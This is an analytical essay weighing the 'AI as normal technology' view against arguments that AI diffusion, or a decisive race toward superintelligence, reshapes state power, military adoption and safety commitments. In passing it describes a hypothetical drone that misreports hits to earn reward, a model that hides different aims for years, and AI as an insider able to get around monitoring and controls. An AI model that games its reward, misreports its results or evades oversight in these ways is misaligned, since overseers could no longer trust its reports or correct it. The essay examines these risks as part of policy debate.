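In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans working in teams with simple software. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans already do nearly as well as possible in both areas because so much depends on chance.

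The LessWrong reply *ai is not normal technology* says both predictions are already being falsified. For forecasting, it cites a Forecasting Research Institute finding that language models had passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. If recent trends continue, the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. This puts the prediction in danger, but matching individual superforecasters would fall short of clearly beating a team of them.

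In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI will make human forecasters better. This is true, but it could make the prediction impossible to test, since a human who copies the AI's forecasts will never do worse than the AI. A fairer test would be whether a human using the AI forecasts better than the AI alone. In chess, human players improved on the best programs' play for a time, but according to the LessWrong reply they had stopped doing so by about 2013.

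The evidence on persuasion is weaker. The reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-on-one debates. But people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, and the prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests. The reply also mentions suicides linked to chatbots. These are serious harms, but they do not show whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a manipulative person would be.

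### Adoption, revenue and jobs

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor use these figures to show that people can have access to a technology without depending on it. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

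Programmers have adopted AI much faster. In mid-2025 Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 30% of the company's code. By September 2026, according to Narayanan, AI was writing nearly 100% of the code at many companies and teams. But those teams were releasing software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. So early adoption can take a year or two even if adaptation takes decades.

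Narayanan explained in the keynote why this had not put software engineers out of work. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of their job, and the rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, an engineer would become at most 1.5 times as productive. He also said his team had examined companies that blamed layoffs on AI, and all of them were under financial pressure anyway.

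Other professions have also survived predictions of their end. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their numbers have grown. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation was nearly as good as theirs almost a decade ago. These cases show that automating a task doesn't always eliminate the job, partly because people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. They are weaker evidence about the effects of an AI that could also do the new tasks people move on to.

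Revenue is harder to interpret. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, suggested in mid-2025 that the simplest measure of how much AI matters is what people will pay for it, and that this spending was growing at a historic rate. High spending shows that customers expect AI to be valuable, but firms also paid for electric power long before they knew how to use it well. A rise in output per worker would be better evidence that firms had adapted to AI.

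According to a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* (2026), Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The results on general assistant tasks suggest that this had not happened by mid-2026.

### The "profoundly abnormal" objections

Scott Alexander is also a member of the AI Futures Project and helped write *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the essay. The group sees the main disagreement as whether AI will start to improve itself within about ten years. If it does, the group expects AI to overcome most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

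The reply also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, although the boldest will set the pace of adoption. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its owners briefly took it down, and millions of people went back to using it when it returned. The reply also cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

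The two sides are partly measuring different things. Average use indicates when AI will raise national productivity, but the boldest users may determine when it first causes a disaster. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories are skilled at using AI and face little regulation, so the delays that affect hospitals hardly apply to them.

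Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander was talking past them. They don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. This argument is convincing for medicine, where a drug trial takes years however clever its designer is, but less so for software, mathematics and hacking, where an AI can run its experiments on a computer. An AI that was superhuman only in those fields could still be dangerous.

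The two sides also disagree about how much real-world experience an AI needs. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades because current AI learns inefficiently. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need far fewer hours on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect fundamental research problems to make such an AI hard to build, and they doubt that the AI community is good at finding new approaches.

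The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is near human level, but doubts that they would work against a much more capable system. It compares the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency needs good computer security, but it must also make sure its own officers aren't working for the enemy, because an insider can get around many of its defenses. If this comparison is right, alignment becomes more important as AI gains abilities and access.

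The group's strongest objection is to the idea of speculative risk. In early March 2020, some people played down the coronavirus because its global spread still depended on unproven assumptions. They were uncertain, but they acted as if they knew they were safe. People could make the same mistake with AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and, if it is, a 20% chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is 2%, the same as if we knew the danger was real and the chance of catastrophe was 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject these numbers because nobody has a sound basis for estimating them. But without numbers we still don't know that the risk is small, and if research can settle the question, as they say, that is a reason to do it early.

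### What has to be true for the ordinary view to hold

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The economic argument rests on fewer assumptions. It holds only if most important work continues to depend on things AI can't speed up much, such as trials, laws and the reorganization of firms, and if AI doesn't soon become able to do most jobs in full. It could still hold if some firms adopted AI recklessly, because it is about the economy as a whole.

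The safety argument holds only if three conditions are met, and a single reckless developer could be enough to make it wrong. First, companies and governments must refuse to give AI dangerous amounts of power before it has earned their trust, even when a competitor does not wait. Second, AI's behavior in minor jobs must be a good guide to its behavior in major ones, or outside controls must stop it when it behaves differently. Third, the first serious failures must be small enough for people to recover and learn from them.

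Both arguments also assume that AI will not improve itself so fast that people have no time to react. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. In the joint statement, they agreed that their framework would have failed or stopped being useful if anyone developed and deployed "strong AGI" within the next decade. By "strong AGI" they meant AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

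Finally, using the ordinary view to guide national policy requires assuming that military competition won't overwhelm civilian safeguards. Military and civilian AI are hard to keep apart because the same companies serve both markets. In mid-2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

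## The view that an ordinary technology can still shift power between states

An ordinary technology can change which countries are powerful, even if inventing it first brings no lasting advantage. People who apply this idea to AI agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI's effects depend on diffusion, but they are more worried about falling behind. They think the competition between the United States and China has no finish line, and that whichever country spreads AI through more of its economy and armed forces will be richer and stronger in a few decades. A government that accepts this has more reason to worry about slow adoption of existing models than to rush the release of the next one.

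### Ding's diffusion theory

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest case for this view in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review by Wellisz (2024) for the International Monetary Fund, explains that Ding disputes a popular theory that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by dominating the most important new industries and collecting the profits while their lead lasted. Ding gives more weight to general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he points out that nearly every sector of an economy can adopt such a technology. He thinks the speed of adoption depends much more on how many competent engineers and technicians a country trains than on its star inventors.

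Ding tests the theory on three periods. He attributes Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, whereas the popular account credits its cotton mills. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. In the late 19th century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts to make everything from sewing machines to farm equipment.

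The third case is Japan. Wellisz recalls that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the leading economic power through consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan took the lead in memory chips, but the United States gained more productivity from computers. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, attribute this partly to American universities, which adjusted faster to the demand for computing skills.

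Each case has other possible explanations. The United States had a much larger home market than Germany and more natural resources. Japan's growth slowed after a property and stock bubble burst around 1990, and its workforce was aging. Three cases are too few to separate these causes from the supply of engineers. The cases are better evidence against the popular theory, because Germany and Japan both dominated important new industries but neither became the leading economy.

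Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to train the range of people that AI requires. He acknowledges that this depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, and that such forecasts are speculative.

### How electricity changed armies

*Engines of Power* extends the theory to war, with electricity as its main case. People in the late 19th century expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. No such machine appeared, but electricity gradually improved many military tasks through searchlights, telegraphs, radio and better aiming of naval guns. Even experts had trouble predicting which uses would matter. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

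Electricity also strengthened armies through the factories that supplied them. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were making 30,000 a year.

These changes took decades, and some of the obstacles were organizational. Before radio, a captain out of sight of land took orders from nobody. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

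Ding and Dafoe predict that armies gain most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry. They test this prediction on Russia. The Russian navy pioneered electronic warfare in 1904 by jamming Japanese radio, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. But Russia had few electrical engineers and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the equipment and training to encrypt their messages, so the Germans knew the Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

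Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have few civilian uses and need a narrower set of skills, to check whether Russia was bad at adopting new technology in general. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best were as good as any foreign design. This suggests that its weakness was specifically in electrical industry. But an empire that could afford 18 good submarines might still have been too poor to equip an army of millions with radios. The generals at Tannenberg also failed to support each other, which better equipment might not have fixed.

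If AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects could come as late as the 2050s. That date rests only on an analogy, and Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer technologies have produced benefits sooner. Some military effects are already here. According to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), both sides in Ukraine have drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

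### Industrialization as a counterexample

Industrialization shifted power between states, although Alexander's examples of electricity, cars and computers suggest that ordinary technologies leave the balance of power much as it was. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst, wrote in Foreign Affairs (2023) that industrialization turned coal, steel and oil into sources of military strength, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. At the height of the Second World War, the Allies were making more than 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers.

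The 80% figure exaggerates the effect, because Europeans had conquered much of the Americas long before they had factories. But the change in power was enormous. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820 and less than a tenth in 1913. No single machine gave Europe a decisive advantage, and the process took more than a century. So an ordinary technology can still allow some countries to dominate others.

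This does not refute Alexander's narrower claim that a country loses little by falling *somewhat* behind in an ordinary technology. Industrial latecomers often did well. Germany industrialized after Britain but was making more steel by the end of the 19th century. Japan started even later and defeated Russia in 1905. The countries that suffered most were generations behind, which is not comparable to a gap of a few months between AI laboratories.

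A short head start can matter much less than the speed of adoption. Suppose a technology doubles a country's output per worker once everyone has adopted it, and adoption is steady. Country A starts three months before country B but takes 30 years to finish, while B takes 15. B catches up six months after A starts. When B finishes, A is about halfway through and B's output per worker is about a third higher.

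In reality, adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. A could copy B's methods once it noticed it was losing, though organizations are harder to copy than software. The calculation also assumes that A can't use its three months to gain something permanent.

### Competition without a finish line

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, applies similar reasoning to the present competition between the United States and China in his Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race*. He divides the competition into several areas: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and the integration of AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not guarantee a lead in the others. Kahl reports that American firms control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms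 about 10%, but China could still lead in putting AI into machines and in selling cheaper systems abroad. He thinks the most plausible outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different areas.

Kahl and Mitre's earlier piece, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, described five races, including one to integrate AI into national security organizations and another to integrate it into the economy. A country could therefore build the best model and still lose most of the races.

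The historian Niall Ferguson, the researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also think the two countries have opposite strengths. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese account of their October essay, they wrote that the United States has the best chips and models but an inadequate power grid, while China has ample electricity and strong manufacturing but lacks the best chips. They also doubt that a great power can afford technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare at once. In 2024 the United States spent more on interest (about $881 billion) than on defense (about $874 billion). If the three writers are right, a country could weaken itself by spending too much on the race.

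Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years working with China, distinguishes four kinds of competition in Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society:

- In a simple race, the first to reach a benchmark wins.
- In an arms race, each side relies on secrecy and tries to deny technology to the other.
- In an innovation race, there are many rounds and can be many winners.
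- In a platform race, success depends on how many people build on a country's technology, and the contest never ends.

He thinks the United States is investing mainly in the first two and China increasingly in the last two. He cites as evidence ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has passed 100 million daily users, and Alibaba's Qwen models, which have been downloaded over 700 million times. China also accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations.

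Official Chinese policy partly supports this picture. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" guidelines, which aim for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. But China's 2017 national AI plan also aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, so the government wants both widespread adoption and leadership in innovation. Graylin himself says that the companies' open models came out of commercial competition, not a directed national strategy.

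Graylin's figures are weak evidence that China is winning at diffusion. Downloads and daily users show that people have tried a product, but Ding's theory is about whether the technology makes ordinary firms more productive. The robot figures are better evidence, though they cover automation in general, not just AI. Graylin and Ding agree that diffusion matters most, but Graylin thinks China has the better strategy, while Ding thinks America has the better supply of skills.

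### The War Department and "imperfect alignment"

Armed forces have the strongest reason to hurry, since a war could start before AI has fully diffused. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth set out the American military's AI strategy in a memorandum from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Defense Department. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that, for the military, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

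Hegseth does not define alignment. Arbel and Tokson take him to mean alignment between humans and AI, which is the more likely reading in a document about AI. But he may have meant agreement within the department, since elsewhere in the memorandum he tells officials to make sure that existing policy "aligns with" his directives. On either reading, his other orders put speed ahead of caution. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use" of a model, so that developers cannot impose their own restrictions.

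For an army, an aligned system would do what its commanders intend, within the law, even in untested conditions and against an enemy trying to fool it. A drone must be reliable enough to hit targets in fog, but it must also report its results truthfully. If its developers rewarded it for reported hits, it might report hits it never made, and its commander may take much longer to notice this misalignment than a missed shot. A system that obeys every order would also carry out clearly unlawful ones, which soldiers have a duty to refuse. A contract allowing "any lawful use" settles what users may ask of a model, but a model without restrictions can still misunderstand what they want.

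Hegseth's priorities have serious arguments in their favor. Certifying a model for classified work can take over a year, according to Graylin, who cites reports that the American military planned its recent operations against Iran with a model 20 months old. Soldiers using AI in exercises also find faults that engineers miss in a laboratory. Much of the memorandum is a plan for diffusion, despite its language about a race. It gives three million personnel access to leading models, requires each service to appoint someone to integrate AI, and calls adoption rates "decisive variables". Ding and Dafoe's account of the navy's radios suggests that such pressure from above may be necessary.

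But the same tradeoff cannot be right for every use. A clerk can correct a chatbot's mistake in a supply report. One of Hegseth's seven priority projects, however, would use AI agents in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the process of finding and attacking a target, and a mistake there may kill people before anyone can correct it. Frequent updates add to the problem because a new model may behave differently from the one that passed the last test. Hegseth does not estimate either risk for any use.

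Skipping tests can also cause delays. Partly to save money, the US Navy had hardly ever fired its Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead before it entered the Second World War. American submarines had the torpedo from the first day of the war but could not depend on it for almost two years, because it ran too deep and often failed to explode. The navy did not correct all its main faults until autumn 1943.

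Each side's hurry also puts pressure on the other. Scharre warned in Foreign Affairs (2019) that a perceived race in which everyone rushes to deploy unsafe systems was a greater danger than falling behind. Arbel and Tokson add that commanders under such pressure will delegate too much to AI because it is faster than they are. An army may still have to accept a flawed system when the enemy is already using a better one, as armies have in past wars. In peacetime, a few months of testing adds little to a process that takes decades, and speed is a good reason to accept imperfect alignment mainly where people can check the results and reverse mistakes.

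### What this means for delay and alignment

If diffusion decides which countries become powerful, deploying AI slowly sets a country back more than getting new models late. A country that gets each model three months after its rival stays three months behind, but one that takes twice as long to retrain its workers falls further behind every year. Pausing frontier development would then set a country back relatively little, especially if its companies and armies used the time to learn what existing models can do.

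Most alignment work on current systems affects deployment, which has drawbacks, but it can make up for them by letting people use the systems more. Better brakes let railroads run heavier trains at higher speeds, and a company or an army can hand more work to an AI agent if people don't have to check everything it does. The War Department's certification process takes a year, and its target is 30 days. It can either skip most of the process or find much faster ways to test models. Faster testing would require more research on how to tell whether a model is aligned.

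This reason to work on alignment is narrower than the fear of losing control, because it applies only to faults that users notice and that make them reluctant to rely on a system. A model that behaved well for years while hiding different aims would spread as quickly as an aligned one. Trust is also not always necessary for adoption, since millions of people went back to Grok after its "MechaHitler" episode. A careless country might therefore spread AI faster for a time, until an accident turned its public against the technology.

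This view assumes that people must reorganize their work before they benefit from AI. In Ding's theory, trained engineers are the scarce resource, but AI can now do much of an engineer's work. If AI can also integrate itself into factories and armies, computing power may matter more than education, and the United States has far more computing power than China.

It also assumes that rivals can soon match each advance. Arbel and Tokson's best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which appeared in September 2024. Competitors learned from it that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips. Because AI runs on those chips, a country could keep a long lead in hardware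 even if its models were easy to copy.

Finally, this view holds only if nobody can turn a short lead into a permanent one. The writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes for the Lowy Institute, prefers to talk of winning "the AI future" rather than a race, but he makes an exception for an immediately decisive advantage. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, notes that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect larger models to keep improving at predictable rates. If the models do, he writes, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform the entire strategic landscape, long before most countries finish adopting the AI they already have.

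## The view that AI is decisive and must be won

If a short lead in AI could become permanent, a country might get only one chance to win. People who draw this conclusion have to believe that somebody will soon build superintelligence, that whoever builds it first could dominate everyone else, and that a democracy, even a flawed one, would do less harm with that power than a dictatorship would.

### How a lead could become decisive

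The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing a little over threefold a year, and that better algorithms were increasing what a given amount of computing power could do at the same rate, for a combined tenfold improvement each year. He extended these trends and concluded that AI could plausibly do any remote worker's job by about 2027.

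He expected such an AI to speed up AI research. A developer could run millions of copies, which might make ten years' worth of progress in algorithms in a year or less, an improvement of about 100,000 times based on the old rate. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought vastly superhuman AI would follow about a year after AGI and would give its owner a decisive military advantage by accelerating every field of science and technology.

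Aschenbrenner compares this advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were a few decades more advanced than Iraq's. The coalition destroyed thousands of tanks and lost a few dozen. If superintelligence made weapons research ten times as fast, a country only two years ahead could have weapons 20 years more advanced than its rival's. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is weak evidence about whether such a gap would be decisive against China.

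### Why a defeat could be permanent

Dictators depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow failed to seize power partly because some of their troops would not attack the Russian parliament. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that AI could remove this limit on repression, because an autocrat would no longer need people to carry out orders. His argument is a serious reply to Alexander's claim that it would matter little who won, but it is also a reason to fear an American government with an army of obedient machines.

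How bad it would be to lose the race depends on what China would do after winning. It might overthrow other governments, become richer and more influential but leave other countries to govern themselves, or only make its own government impossible to overthrow. The case for accepting a large risk of catastrophe is much stronger if China would overthrow other governments. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, which is some evidence that it would not try to conquer the world. But it claims Taiwan, and countries often become more ambitious as they become more powerful. The United States had a small army and almost no overseas territory in 1895, and it took the Philippines a few years later.

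Aschenbrenner doubts a treaty could remove the danger. During the Cold War, a country that secretly built a few extra missiles would still have faced nuclear retaliation. But if superintelligence is decisive, a few months of secret research might be enough to win, and each side would know the other was tempted to cheat. So he expects any agreement to be very unstable if the race is close.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it would probably be good to slow AI development if there were an elegant way to do it. But there is no coordinated global slowdown, so he expects companies and countries to continue competing. Governments are partly choosing not to coordinate, and one that refuses to negotiate can't use the absence of a treaty as evidence that a treaty is impossible. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump said that the United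 States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reports in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*

### From essays to government policy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a plan for democracies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarizes it as an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to advanced chips. Authoritarian countries that became democratic would share in the economic benefits, and the others would face militaries strengthened by AI. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

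The following month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-like program its first recommendation. It wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and it wanted AI supplies to get the highest priority rating for defense orders. The recommendation doesn't mention alignment.

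In his UN speech, Trump repeated his slogan that whoever wins AI wins, now calling the technology "super intelligence" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). He also claimed a large lead over China (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*) and said he would not "stifle growth" of the technology, which he described as bigger than the industrial revolution. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) contrasts this position with recent calls by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to pace the technology.

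In the speech, Trump treated AI's dangers as ordinary but its rewards as decisive, which is the combination Alexander complained about. He said that "every major new technology brings challenges, and superintelligence is no exception", and he compared people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. Both claims about AI could be true, but only if a technology powerful enough to settle who rules the world is no harder to control than earlier ones.

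### What supporters of racing think about alignment

Some supporters of racing think alignment is essential and want a large lead because it would buy time to work on it. Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, describes controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem. He thinks a failure during a rapid series of improvements could easily be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The argument for a large lead assumes that the lead will last long enough to solve the problem and that the leader will actually slow down.

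The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks there is little to solve in alignment. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called it a superstition that AI would develop its own goals and try to kill people, on the grounds that AI is computer code that people build, own and control. He also wrote there that the greatest risk was Chinese dominance in AI. These views are compatible, because a technology can help a country win a war without having goals of its own. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a more technical argument for optimism in *AI is easy to control* (2023), although they did not argue for racing. They pointed out that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. But a developer who can change billions of numbers may not know which ones to change. Andreessen's position assumes that methods that work on today's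 models will also work on models whose output people can no longer check.

Others accept that misalignment is dangerous but think losing the race would be more dangerous. Hegseth takes this position in his memorandum on military AI, if "imperfect alignment" there refers to AI systems. Transformer quotes Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense contractor Palantir, as saying that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

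This position depends on weighing the harm of a rival's victory against the harm of losing control of AI, which its supporters rarely do in numbers. Suppose that skipping safety work raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and its chance of losing control of AI by 5 points. Skipping it then makes sense only if a rival's victory would be at least a quarter as bad as losing control. If the risk of losing control rises by 15 points, a rival's victory would have to be at least three quarters as bad. Someone who expects loss of control to mean human extinction would have to consider Chinese rule extremely bad to accept that risk.

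### A lead as a safety budget

Aschenbrenner wants a large lead so that the leader could use part of it for safety work. A developer 12 months ahead could stop improving its models for up to 12 months, work only on alignment and still be first. If it instead slowed to half its rival's speed, it would lose half a month of its lead every month, so the lead would last 24 months. At three quarters of the rival's speed, the lead would last 48 months.

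To use this budget, the developer has to know how large its lead is. Suppose its best estimate is 12 months, but the true figure is equally likely to be 6, 12 or 18. If it stops for ten months, it has a one in three chance of falling behind. To be sure of staying first, it has to stop for less than six months, so uncertainty halves the budget. Rivals have good reason to hide their progress, and a developer that wants an excuse to continue has an incentive to overestimate its rivals.

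The developer also has to keep its model secret. If a rival steals the model four months into the pause, the developer loses the other eight months of its lead, and the rival can start improving the stolen copy while the developer is still waiting. Aschenbrenner wrote that American laboratories were handing their key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". A report by the research organization RAND describes a level of security, called SL5, that would stop the most capable governments' highest-priority operations. When Anthropic (2026) announced a new safety policy in February 2026, it quoted RAND's judgment that this level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model and train a better one, so the American advantage in computing power would preserve some of the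 lead.

Even if a country protects its lead, its leading company may not be able to use that lead to slow down. The United States might be a year ahead of China while its leading company is only a few weeks ahead of another American company. The leading company could not pause for a year without losing first place, even though the country could pause that long without falling behind China. To use the national lead, the companies would have to slow down together, through an agreement or a law. Supporters of racing therefore have a strong reason to want domestic regulation, and this weakens the claim that competition with China rules it out.

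Finally, the leader has to be willing to use its lead to pause at the right time. Alignment researchers may learn most by studying the most capable models, so the best time to pause is probably just before AI becomes dangerous. But if AI is speeding up research by then, each month of delay will give up more progress than it would have earlier, so the temptation to continue will be strongest at that point.

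### Whether leaders have spent their leads

The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. The United States started it because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The Americans had been years ahead without knowing it, but they did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, and almost everyone else stayed. The United States had other reasons to continue because it was still at war with Japan, but leaders in a race will often have such reasons.

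AI companies have made their safety commitments more dependent on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic made a larger change on February 24, 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped a commitment to stop developing and deploying more dangerous models if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the policy's first version, from September 2023, contained this commitment. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said that the safety levels "implicitly"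 required the company to "temporarily pause training".

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives competition as the main reason for weakening the company's promise. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

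Besides competition, Anthropic gave two other reasons in its February announcement. It wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had been slow to act on safety. It also credited the old policy with some successes. The policy had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months.

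*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal post about the policy change, points out that earlier versions of the policy always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair defense against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the company never fully bound itself to pause, even though many people thought it had.

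Anthropic's current policy still commits it to using a lead to make time for safety in one case. If it has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay only while it believes it has "a significant lead". It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't promise one.

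Anthropic may already have met the first part of the condition about its lead. The policy calls models "highly capable" if they reach its threshold for automating AI research, which includes a doubling of the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic says it has met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. The second part is much harder to satisfy, because several companies are competing at the frontier and none can see the others' internal work. If Anthropic isn't sure how far ahead it is, this commitment does not require it to delay.

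On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks to develop better protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Raschka found that the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind, and six weeks is almost half of that gap, so the delay is a real sacrifice for a company that depends on sales.

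But the announcement concerned general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that delays a release can still train models and use them in its own research, so it can lose customers without losing any of its lead in development. If the decisive events of a takeoff happen inside laboratories, a pause in training would matter more than a delayed release. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also urged pauses in training at the federal level, which would also stop its competitors.

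### The charge that the race serves the industry

Many of the people who say America must win the race would profit from the policies they recommend. Transformer gives many examples. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restrictions on American innovation would help Chinese companies. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Palantir and Scale AI pushed for more military spending on AI and won large contracts. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay. It now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centers.

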